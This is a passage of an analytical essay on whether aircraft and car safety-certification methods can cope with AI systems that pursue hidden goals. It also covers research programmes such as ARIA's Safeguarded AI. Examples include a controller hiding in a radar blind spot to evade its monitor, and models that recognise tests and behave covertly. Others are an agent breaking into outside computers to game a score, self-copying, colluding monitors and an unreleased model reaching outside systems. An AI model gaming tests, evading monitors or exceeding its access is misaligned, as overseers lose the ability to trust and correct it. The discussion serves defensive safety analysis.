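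For now, EASA reduces the danger by limiting how critical an AI component's function can be. In its 2024 concept paper, the agency said it would initially accept components that learn from labelled examples only if they contained no parts at levels A or B, and components that learn without labels only at level D. A hidden goal in an accepted component could still cause harm, but the limits keep such components out of functions whose failure would be catastrophic.

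The agency's definition of AI has also changed. The 2024 paper, following an early draft of the EU's AI Act, described technology that works towards "human-defined objectives". Waller's EASA slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, use "explicit or implicit objectives" instead. An implicit objective could be one that nobody wrote down, so the new wording fits the staring camera better. However, the definition only determines which systems the guidance covers, and doesn't require a developer to find out what the implicit objective is.

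Other parts of European policy take the possibility of losing control of AI seriously. *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a Finnish broadcaster in August 2026 that the EU considers it one of the most serious security risks. She pointed to the AI Act as the response. EASA's proposed specifications carry over the Act's section on high-risk systems, which includes data governance and human oversight, but the Act's duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models are in a different chapter.

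### People can write down the intended function

The evidence that authorities accept rests on at least five assumptions, which are so reasonable for a brake valve that engineers seldom need to state them. The delivery van example shows what happens to each assumption when a system has a goal. In training, the van's controller earned points for early deliveries and lost points whenever its safety filter braked. The designers wanted quick, safe driving, but the controller learned to arrive early without triggering the filter.

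Nearly all certification evidence assumes that people can write down what the system is for. EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities begin by asking an applicant what task the system supports and what it should not be used for. Formal verification depends even more on this assumption, because a proof compares a program with a specification. A Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety.

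A system's goal can cause trouble even when its specification is clear. This differs from the familiar problem of vague specifications, such as those for cameras that have to recognise pedestrians. A delivery van's specification might say that it must deliver parcels, obey speed limits and keep a safe distance. The van could do all this and still park across a hospital's ambulance entrance to save two minutes. If the company adds a rule about ambulance entrances, the van might block a fire station instead. The specification then has to list everything people don't want the van to do, as well as what they do want. That list is short for a brake valve, which can do very little, but it grows with every new thing a system is able to do.

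### Failures don't react to countermeasures

Safety engineers look for faults, gaps in the design, and disturbances of limited size. Military & Aerospace Electronics lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the abnormal conditions that engineers examine for aircraft software. ISO 26262 and aircraft safety assessment deal mainly with faults, SOTIF with gaps, and reachability analysis with disturbances. None of these problems changes in response to what engineers do about it.

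This is why fixing problems one at a time usually works. Suppose the van might take a dangerous shortcut in ten different ways, each of which happens by chance on one trip in 1,000. Together they affect about 1% of trips. If engineers remove nine of them, this falls to 0.1%.

The result is different for a controller that takes short cuts to save time. If it has ten short cuts, runs late on 1% of trips, and then takes whichever one is still available, removing nine still leaves it taking a short cut on 1% of trips. Only removing the last one lowers that rate, and the engineers may not know it exists. A search for triggering conditions could still find individual short cuts, but the number removed would no longer be a good measure of the remaining risk.

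### Behaviour under test matches behaviour in service

Statistical evidence about a learned component assumes that the component behaves in service as it did in the test. The bound on a runway detector's error rate depends on this assumption, as does the evidence from a falsification search that finds no violation. Ladkin quotes a NASA description of how engineers check an adaptive flight controller by simulating very large numbers of randomly chosen states. Engineers learn little from these simulations if the controller behaves differently in a simulator than in flight.

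Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years on false evidence. Their software detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The exhaust controls worked fully during the test, but the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board. People at Volkswagen chose to cheat, and the software had no goals of its own, but the approval process had relied on a test that the product could detect.

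AI models can recognise tests without anyone programming them to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported that they had trained OpenAI's models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information that a user would want. In tests of the model o3, covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%. However, the trained models wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if they appeared to recognise a test and more often if they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from recognising tests.

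Even a small effect of this kind spoils the statistics. The usual bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. Now suppose the system recognises a share q of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only n(1 − q) tests count, and the bound becomes

failure rate in service ≤ 3 / (n(1 − q))

Three million tests without a failure would normally support a claim of one failure in a million. If the system recognises 99% of them as tests, only the other 30,000 count, and the results support a claim of only one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the results don't support any claim. The company doesn't know what fraction of the tests the system recognises, and asking the system isn't a reliable way to find out.

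This problem affects formal proofs much less. If a verifier proves that a network's output stays within limits for every possible input, the proof covers inputs on the road as well as in the laboratory. For properties that someone can specify, this is a strong argument for proof over testing. Monitoring in service also helps, because the car is doing its real job, but it finds any difference in behaviour only after people have been exposed to it.

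### Harm passes only through the states and actuators in the model

Becker and colleagues could work through a complete list of a brake controller's commands because the controller can act on the world only through its valves. Control barrier functions and reachability analysis also need such a list. Their formulas include only certain states, such as speed and distance, and certain commands, so they can't rule out harm that happens through anything else.

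Many newer systems can act through more than physical controls. The van's controller, for example, might also send messages to customers. If it learns that each customer who waits in the road saves it 40 seconds, it may ask customers to wait there. A message doesn't steer the van or release its brake, so the safety filter has nothing to correct, and the van keeps a safe distance from the car ahead throughout.

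Software agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks over many steps, could have many more ways to pursue a goal. For example, an agent being scored on a hacking exercise might break into another company's computers to find out how the scoring works. It would be trying to raise its score, much as the staring camera does, but through machines that were never part of the exercise, and no barrier function for a vehicle has a variable that represents such a break-in.

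The definition of harm creates another gap. TR 5469 takes its definition from IEC 61508, where harm means physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. An AI system that copied itself to an outside computer might cause none of these at the time. A hazard analysis that began with injuries could easily omit the copying, even though the copying would make later injuries harder to prevent.

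### The monitor is independent of what it monitors

Runtime assurance depends on a monitor that keeps working when the complex controller fails, but people sometimes remove that protection. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. According to Ladkin, the car, a Volvo, had a factory-fitted automatic braking system, but it was disabled in favour of Uber's own, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

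A controller that loses points whenever its monitor intervenes also has an incentive to evade the monitor, which it could do without switching anything off. If the van's filter measures distance with one radar, the controller could learn to drive slightly to one side of a tall lorry, where the radar loses its target. An engineer reading the logs would take this for a driving habit.

This invalidates the calculation that makes runtime assurance attractive. In the earlier example, the controller issued one dangerous command in 1,000 flight hours and the monitor randomly missed one in a million of them, which gave one accident in a billion hours. If the controller exploits the monitor's blind spots for 1% of its dangerous commands, the rate is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one accident in 100,000 hours. This is 10,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures, even though neither the controller nor the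 monitor has become less reliable in ordinary tests.

Adding monitors helps only if they stay independent. Even separately written programs tend to contain the same mistakes. Learned monitors that could exchange messages with the controller might also cooperate with it, and an engineer couldn't estimate how often that would happen from each part's individual failure rate.

### A safety filter ignores motive

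There is a good answer to much of this. A safety filter doesn't need to know why a controller issues a command. If S is the safe set, the proof behind the filter has this form:

if x is in S, then f(x, u, d) is also in S, for every command u that the filter passes and every disturbance d within the limits

This statement holds whatever the controller intends, whether it is a sleepy pilot, a buggy program or a machine whose goal is to crash. After each step the system is still in S, so the statement keeps applying for as long as the system runs. A cleverer controller can't force the system out of S, because the proof covers every sequence of commands it could choose. Reachability also assumes the worst disturbance at every moment, which is pessimistic enough for most people worried about advanced AI.

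For collisions with terrain, this answer seems right. The ground doesn't move, engineers have maps of it and know how aircraft move, and an aircraft can hit it only by flying into it. In the Guardrails flights, a human pilot tried to enter a forbidden area and could not. A ground-collision filter of similar quality should likewise stop a learned controller with a goal of its own from flying into the ground, as long as the controller can't switch the filter off, feed it false data or change its code. For this hazard, engineers don't have to detect the goal or worry about how the controller behaves in tests.

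The answer gets weaker as a system gains other ways to act. The van's messages to customers aren't part of the command u, so the filter doesn't check them. The messages may also affect the disturbance d. Designers set limits on d by studying how people normally behave on the road, and people who have just received a message from the van may behave differently. If they do, the proof is still mathematically valid, but the limits it assumes may no longer hold.

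Designers can try to add the missing routes to the model. This is practical for some routes, such as the position of a second vehicle, although each new variable makes reachability much harder to compute. It doesn't work for a message, because no one has an equation for what its reader will do. Removing the route is more reliable. A van that can only steer, brake and accelerate comes much closer to meeting the mathematical assumptions than one that can also write to customers and order its own repairs. Certification already encourages this by approving narrow functions one at a time, which may protect people from goals that no standard mentions. This approach is much less useful to a company whose product is valuable because it can do almost anything on a computer.

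### Security standards look for attackers outside the system

A different reply is that both industries already have rules against intelligent opponents, who search for gaps and adapt to countermeasures. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to manage cyber security to get type approval, and ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering involved. For aircraft, the main document is DO-326A. Engineers who follow these documents ask what an attacker might want, how he could get in and what damage he could do.

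The methods would work on a learned component if engineers listed it as a potential attacker. Under ISO/SAE 21434, they can judge how feasible an attack is from the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, access and equipment it needs. A hacker might need months to learn how a van's brakes communicate. The van's learned controller is already connected to the brakes, has permission to send commands and runs all day, so it would count as a very capable attacker on several of these measures.

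But the standards don't require anyone to make that analysis. Aviation guidance defines the threat as unauthorised electronic interaction resulting from human action. In TR 5469's section on malicious inputs, the danger also comes from outside, through sensor data or poisoned training data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text recommends an analysis of possible attackers and victims. In some cases it allows developers to omit protection if the only possible victims are the possible attackers themselves, so whether protection is needed can depend on who is listed.

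Security measures against outsiders can also help an insider. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320 deliberately flew it into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He was alone in the cockpit, and the captain couldn't get back in through the reinforced door, which airlines had introduced to stop hijackers. The aircraft worked as designed, and its computers accepted the co-pilot's commands because he was entitled to give them. Encryption and passwords between a car's computers have the same weakness. They check where a command comes from, so they would let through a harmful command from a learned controller, which is a legitimate source.

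Security engineers can guard against insiders by giving each component only the permissions it needs, keeping logs that it can't edit, and requiring a second approval for dangerous actions. A manufacturer could apply all of these measures to a learned controller today. But this would be the manufacturer's choice, because it can meet the security standards by defending the controller against attackers, without treating the controller itself as a possible attacker.

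## Attempts to use these methods on general-purpose AI

Researchers have tried to adapt safety filters, proofs and safety cases to general-purpose AI systems such as language models, and some of them worked on the original methods. Clark Barrett helped develop Reluplex, and Jaime Fisac co-wrote the survey of safety filters by Hsu and colleagues. This work has different funders from the original methods. The two main programmes that pay for it belong to public research agencies, and no authority requires the programmes' results before anyone may sell a chatbot.

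### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) starts from a comparison with aircraft. It argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to show that their systems are safe, and that tests alone can't show this. A deceptive system could recognise the tests, and people's behaviour may also change. For example, drivers might become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them, and a million safe test miles would then no longer support the same safety claim.

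Their alternative has three components:

- A world model predicts what each output of the AI system would do to the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that holds if the world model is right.

For the car driving towards a wall, the world model is the equation for its motion, with brakes that decelerate it at 6 m/s². The specification is that the distance to the wall never falls below zero, and the verifier outputs the proof that braking in time ensures this. The paper applies the same scheme to much harder problems. In one example, an AI system decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may make. The world model has to relate molecular structure to disease, and the verifier has to show that each sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

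Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a black-box simulator trained on data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: people judge by intuition | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
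| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 9: a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure |

They consider a verifier strong enough only at level 8 or above. The falsification searches used for cars are at about level 4. Astrée's proof about the A340's flight software is at about level 9, but its specification covers only run-time errors. A high level for one component can't make up for a low level in another. For example, a flawless proof based on a black-box simulator shows only that the system is safe in the simulator.

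Proofs about large systems take a lot of expert work, so the paper proposes training AI to write them. A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that found it. The paper's plan for self-driving cars also includes runtime assurance, in which a backup keeps the car to a smaller core of safety rules when it leaves the conditions the world model describes.

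### ARIA's programme and the National Science Foundation's

David Dalrymple was also the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with an announced budget of £59 million. ARIA originally planned three strands: a platform for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications in critical physical systems. It hoped the results would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", which lets an output through when there is a mathematical guarantee of its safety.

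ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand before its main phase began. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, a non-profit organisation was to receive £18 million, and up to five teams were funded for three and a half months to write proposals. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he expected many of the capabilities the money was meant to buy to arrive soon anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the teams.

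The £18 million went instead to the platform, whose purpose widened from the control of physical systems to software and hardware in general. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cyber security. For a demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

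Ammann's plan mentions aircraft mainly in an appendix of possible applications, which also lists car control units and airspace management. The programme draws on aviation most clearly through a military project, DARPA's HACMS, which put formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. The verified parts withstood sustained attacks by hired hackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. The plan's later applications include control systems with a Simplex design, certified as a whole. There isn't much time for them, because the programme ends in 2027. ARIA's current funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, says the agency expects to fund a small number of projects from proposals submitted by the end of October 2026.

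The US National Science Foundation began a smaller programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023 with Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. The programme had a planned budget of $20 million over two years. In its call for proposals, the agency acknowledged that proving a learned system safe for every possible input may be impossible. Researchers could instead generate test conditions systematically, as long as these were realistic and suitably pessimistic, but they had to state precisely what safety meant for the whole system.

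That is close to what an aviation authority wants from a developer. But the call was also open to ways to inspect a trained model's internal logic and find behaviour that tests miss. Such methods could help people find a hidden goal.

### Conversation as a control problem

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes putting a safety filter on a conversation. Suppose a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The advice to pour the corn into a bowl is harmless, but the child may choose a metal bowl and put it in the microwave a minute later. A program that checks each message for harmful content would not flag this advice. The conversation is in a similar position to the car in the earlier example when it hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer stop.

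In their filter, the state z is the AI system's internal representation of the conversation and the world. The failure set contains the states in which the system judges that someone may have suffered serious harm, such as injury or financial ruin. The AI plays against an imagined opponent, who chooses the worst things the person might plausibly do:

V(z) = max over the AI's strategies of min over permitted human behaviour of the lowest margin at any later time

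The margin measures the distance from the failure set. If a planned message would make V negative, the filter replaces it with a safer one, such as "take a bowl that is marked microwave-safe".

The result depends heavily on what the designer allows the opponent to do. If the child may do anything, she may microwave metal even after a warning, so the filter blocks nearly every useful message. If the designer assumes that people follow clear warnings, the filter blocks the first message and passes the second. But that assumption fails for a child who doesn't know what "microwave-safe" means, just as the assumption about the brakes failed on the wet road.

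Bajcsy and Fisac prove that, whatever the AI's goal, the conversation never enters the failure set if the monitor approves the starting state and the person's behaviour stays within the permitted range. However, the failure set exists only in the AI's representation. If the AI wrongly represents the bowl as ceramic, the microwave may catch fire even though the theorem still holds.

In the suggested design, the monitor also reads the internal state of the model it supervises, so a model with goals of its own could mislead the monitor about the conversation. By contrast, the F-16's Auto GCAS relies on a terrain map, and the pilot can't change the terrain.

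Bajcsy and Fisac showed GPT-4 a conversation about popcorn and asked whether the user might have been harmed. Its answer included unsuitable bowls, trapped steam and overheating. They present this as anecdotal evidence that language models can recognise hazards. They also expect learned filters to offer only statistical assurance for the foreseeable future, which would not rule out very rare disasters.

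### Filters on language models

Their research groups have since built filters for agents that act on a user's behalf. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines failure by outcomes instead of words. For example, a shopping agent fails if the user's bank balance falls below a month's living costs.

Suppose a user has £2,000 and needs £1,500. The agent wants to sign up for a service that costs £300 now and another £400 next week, with no way to cancel. The margin is £200 after the first payment, so a check of the next step would pass the purchase. After the second payment it is −£200. The filter has to learn to look that far ahead, which it does by trial and error, using this rule to score each action:

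Q = (1 − γ)·m + γ·min{m, Q′}

Here m is the margin immediately after the action, Q′ is the score of the best next action, and γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the future counts. With γ = 0.9, signing up scores 0.1·200 + 0.9·(−200) = −160, so the filter blocks it. With γ = 0.4, it would score +40 and the filter would allow it.

The scores also let the filter choose the action with the highest Q instead of refusing. This matters when doing nothing is dangerous, such as when an agent steering a car declines to act in front of an obstacle. Pandya and colleagues tested their filters in simulations of driving, online shopping and advice to a driver. They report that the filters recognised unsafe actions more accurately than filters trained on the wording of outputs, without making the agents worse at their tasks. The same filter can also work with different agents without access to their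 weights, so it depends less on the model it supervises. But in these settings a simulator can measure harm as a quantity, such as a distance or a bank balance.

Other researchers filter the text itself. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a filter that removes undesirable candidates for the next word. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, intervene earlier, in the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model calculates before it outputs each word. They train a network b on hidden states from answers labelled safe or unsafe, so that b should be positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. Then they use b as a control barrier function.

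Suppose the hidden state h is a single number, b(h) = h, and h is about to move from 0.5 to −0.3, which is unsafe. The filter requires a change of at least −α·b, or 0.3α. With α = 1, the smallest allowed change is 0.3, so the state moves to 0.8 instead. With α = 2, it moves to 1.1. A larger α pushes the model further towards safe text, but also further from what it would otherwise have written.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on four families of models with ten kinds of attack, in which users try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. They report that far fewer attacks succeeded, and that each correction was 58 to 79 times faster than with the closest competing method. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on b having learned the right boundary. The labels apply to whole answers, so even the harmless opening words of a dangerous recipe count as unsafe examples. A new kind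 of attack might also produce a harmful answer that b rates as safe.

Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several messages. *TRACE* (2026) compares its own defence with NBF-LLM, a filter whose barrier function covers the whole conversation. NBF-LLM was trained on four kinds of attack on GPT-3.5-turbo. The comparison used it to protect Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although an aircraft engineer would be reluctant to use one aircraft's equations of motion for another.

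Ordinary barrier functions let a system get arbitrarily close to the edge of the safe set, which leaves no room for errors in the model. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that their filter keeps text generation a fixed distance from the edge. They have demonstrated it only in simulations with a small language model, and the edge still comes from a learned classifier of toxic text.

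### What is missing for a language-model agent

The table compares an aircraft that has a ground collision filter with a language-model agent that can use a computer.

| Part of the filter | Aircraft | Language-model agent | Missing for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Position, speed and attitude, measured by instruments | The text so far and the model's internal numbers | Reliable measurements of the outside world and of what people believe |
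| Commands | Control surfaces and engine | Messages, code, purchases | A complete list of effects |
| Dynamics | Equations of flight, checked in flight tests | Predictions by a learned model | Tested equations for how people and other software respond |
| Disturbances | Gusts within measured limits | Whatever users, websites and other agents do | Justified limits |
| Safe set | States from which the aircraft can still pull up | A boundary learned from examples or trial and error | A definition of harm that covers every use |
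| Backup action | Roll level and pull up | Refuse, ask a person, or take a learned safe action | An action known to be safe in every situation |

Of the missing pieces, the backup action is probably the easiest to supply. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a software agent can usually just stop, and most users would lose only time. Stopping is riskier in some cases, such as when an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records. A designer could require the agent to make a restorable copy before each such step, though a copy wouldn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending a message that someone has already read.

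The dynamics and the definition of harm are much harder to specify for general-purpose AI than for cars and aircraft. A larger model may predict people better, but engineers can't check those predictions in a wind tunnel or let people come to harm to find the edge of the safe set.

### Safety cases at AI laboratories

Safety cases are easier to apply to general-purpose AI because they don't require equations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and describes the debate about safety cases for the most capable AI systems as still new. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute have all worked on such cases.

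A developer's main argument in a safety case may be that the model isn't capable of causing a disaster. This argument relies on tests, so it fails if the model deliberately does badly on them. If the model is capable enough to cause a disaster, the developer can argue that monitoring and restrictions would stop it even if it tried. This is another form of runtime assurance, so it needs monitors that stay independent of the model. The developer could also argue that the model can be trusted, but this would require evidence about its goals.

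AI laboratories have also borrowed the idea of levels. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are the same kind of scheme as the integrity levels in ISO 26262. However, ISO 26262 sets each level by grading a specific hazard in specific driving situations, while Anthropic's levels depend mainly on what a model can do.

Laboratories may also need a safety case before a model is finished. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber tests, and the company responded by isolating its models more strictly and restricting their network access and permissions. In September, it published a post on safety cases for frontier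 training.

Such a case can't rely only on tests of the finished model, because the model changes throughout training and may be able to run programs long before training ends. Much of the evidence has to be about the enclosure, including which networks the model can reach and who would notice an escape. Certification methods fit this part well, since engineers can write down a specification such as "no connection leaves this machine except to these addresses" and partly prove that it holds.

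Aircraft manufacturers must convince an authority, such as the FAA or EASA, that a design is safe. This requirement is the main part of certification that AI laboratories haven't adopted. No American or British agency has to accept a safety case before a company trains or releases a model, so the company that writes the safety case also decides whether it is good enough.

### Can a proof about the world be trusted?

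Critics of formal guarantees for general-purpose AI object that nobody can model the world, or define harm, well enough for a proof to mean much. Proving that an email will do no damage would require knowing what its reader will do next. People also disagree about what counts as harm, such as whether a doctor harms a patient by giving a blunt prognosis. Developers could use a simpler measure that usually goes along with harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a capable system searching for outputs that satisfy the measure can find ones that are still harmful.

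They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This keeps the guarantee valid but may leave it nearly useless. With ε = 1/1,000, an agent that takes 1,000 steps is guaranteed only a 37% chance of staying safe. Raising this to 99.9% requires an ε of one in a million. Showing by observation that ε is that low would take about 3 million steps without an error, in conditions like those of real use. For people, the model can instead allow a set of possible reactions, and the verifier can check them all. This is sound, but if the set were wide enough to include everyone's reactions to an email, the verifier would reject most emails.

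Another, less convincing reply is that the most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if a machine can predict the world that well, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But planning requires less knowledge than proof. A planner needs to find only one plan that works and can correct its mistakes along the way, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome in advance.

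Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they say that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them. A regulator can then challenge each one, but an assumption about how a stranger will react to a message remains hard to test even when it is stated clearly. The researchers also suggest that AI could help improve specifications by finding cases where two proposed versions give different answers.

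They also recommend using formal guarantees alongside other methods, and argue that partial successes would be valuable. Their examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. The objection is much weaker for these examples, because most of the relevant behaviour is that of a machine people designed. ARIA's verified firewall is similar. It could make a water system harder for an AI agent to break into, without anyone having to model the agent's goals. It would not stop an agent that persuades an employee of the water company to let it in.

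## How much of this research would exist without concern about advanced AI

Most of the methods that these programmes adapt are older than the programmes, and there is no sign that the known funders of the original work acted out of concern about advanced AI. People who have that concern and want to fund or do research need to know their counterfactual impact, which is the difference their money or work would make compared with what would happen without it.

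### Years of delay avoided

For research, the difference is mostly one of time, because if one team misses a result, another team usually finds it later. A simple formula is

counterfactual impact = years of delay avoided × value of having the result for one year

The post *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* illustrates this with oxygen, which Carl Scheele discovered in 1772 and Joseph Priestley discovered independently in 1774. Oxygen was hugely important to chemistry, but without Scheele, its discovery would have come only about two years later. The post contrasts Scheele with Richard Montague, who brought tools from logic into the study of meaning in language. If he hadn't, linguists might have gone without those tools for a long time.

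Citation counts don't measure how much safe control research would exist without concern about advanced AI, because they can't show what would have happened without the research. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (Ochiai and Matsuo, 2025) treats this as a problem of cause and effect. *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries?* (johnswentworth, 2024) advises researchers who want a large counterfactual impact to study discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

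In a busy field, another team is often close to the same result. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* describes a study by Hill and Stein, who found more than 1,600 races between teams in a single database of protein structures from 1999 to 2017.

Safe control also looks like a busy research field. Engineers working on Simplex, barrier functions, reachability and shields for reinforcement learning all arrived at the idea of overriding a controller when the system nears the edge of a safe set. Drones would probably have similar overrides today even if one of these lines of work had never existed. In neural network verification, 11 teams entered the 2026 competition, and the field would lose little time if one of them stopped work.

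Some of the duplicated effort is useful. A commenter on the oxygen post argues that a team that reaches a result second understands it well and can build on it quickly. In the verification competition, rival tools also catch each other's false proofs, which a single tool couldn't do.

### Critch's scores

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, scored ten areas of AI research in 2020. His helpfulness score rates how far work in an area helps to prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. His neglect score compares an area's technical progress with the progress he thinks it needs, so a fashionable area can still be neglected. He calls the scores entirely subjective. The table shows his scores out of ten for six of the areas.

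| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Making a model's reasoning understandable | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

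The first row is closest to the research that certification supports. For example, a car that learned to drive on dry roads should notice when it starts to rain and either adapt or pull over. Critch expects this area to become much less neglected, almost to the point of not being neglected at all, because companies can't sell products that fail whenever conditions change. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview from the same year, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he says there is no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon will ignore robustness. He expects the neglected problems to be "stuff that's both hard and not profitable".

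He also scores it low for helpfulness because companies will mostly use progress in robustness to deploy more AI sooner, and because researchers in the area seldom think about how their work will affect society. *When is AI safety research harmful* similarly argues that basic safety work can make weak systems profitable when they would otherwise be too dangerous to sell.

Runtime assurance raises this worry because it lets a manufacturer use a controller that nobody has verified. The harm is probably slight for drones and cars, since a drone with a neural autopilot does little to bring very capable AI closer. The worry is more serious for filters on language-model agents, because companies that use them could decide to give the agents more freedom.

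Critch's forecasts have held up fairly well so far. EASA now lists robustness among what a developer has to show. The forecast about preferences came true even sooner, because chatbot makers found that training on people's ratings made their products much more useful.

That second success complicates the idea that industry will neglect AI systems' goals. If a product pursues the wrong goal in a way customers notice, the company loses sales and has a reason to fix it. The company has much less reason to fix a wrong goal that the system pursues only when nobody is checking, because that goal doesn't hurt sales until it does damage. A post co-written by Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, makes a similar distinction, describing robustness against deliberate attacks as well known among machine-learning researchers and "power-averseness", roughly a system's tendency not to seek power,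 as extremely neglected.

Critch worries most about harm that no single company is responsible for. He compares it to pollution, where each driver gains a little from driving and everyone shares the damage. His example in the interview is getting Uber's and Waymo's cars to cooperate, which he considers one of the easier cases because a country can set rules for every car on its roads. No authority could do the same for AI systems worldwide.

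### Leech's count of academic research

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech (2020) argues that people worried about advanced AI overlook most of the relevant work. He quotes a 2017 estimate that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on making AI safe, and a 2018 estimate that put spending at $9.09 million. The 2018 estimate left out anyone who worked on verification or control for other reasons, which includes nearly everyone whose work helps to certify cars and aircraft.

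Leech starts from a rough count of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and estimates what share of their work is relevant to controlling very advanced systems:

relevant share = C·CS·SL + S·SL

C is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, and S is the share that makes present systems safer. CS is the share of capability research that also helps with present safety, and SL is the share of present safety research that also helps with advanced systems. The first term counts capability research that turns out to help with safety, and the second counts research that was about safety from the start. Leech assumes that a unit of this work is 80% less effective than a unit aimed directly at advanced AI.

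Some invented values show how the model behaves. Suppose C is 80%, S is 5%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. Then

relevant share = 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.9%

With 90,000 academics, this is equivalent to 810 people, or 162 after the 80% discount. For comparison, Leech cites a review of research published in 2019 that included about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. On these values, academia would contribute somewhat more than those researchers did. But if only 1% of present safety work carries over to advanced systems, the 162 falls to 16. Both terms contain this share (SL), so the answer depends largely on its value, which is a guess because nobody has measured it.

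Leech is confident that academia makes a notable contribution but has little confidence in the specific numbers. The model leaves out industry and disciplines other than computer science, and including them would raise the total.

A commenter called Buck gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought the core problems need focused attention and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much. He credited safety work by effective altruists with about 70% of the total value. If the 110 researchers represent all such work, the invented values above would then give a discount of about 94% instead of 80%.

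Another commenter said that Leech's argument would make almost any cause look well funded. Universities do a lot of research on animals, for instance, but that doesn't mean animal welfare gets enough attention. A third suggested separating work that improves a field's general tools from work on the problem itself, and expected general research to bring diminishing returns on a problem outside the field's main interests.

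The third comment describes safe control research well. A faster verifier helps anyone who has a specification, including someone who wants to prove that a program can't copy itself off a computer, but it doesn't help anyone write a specification of good intentions.

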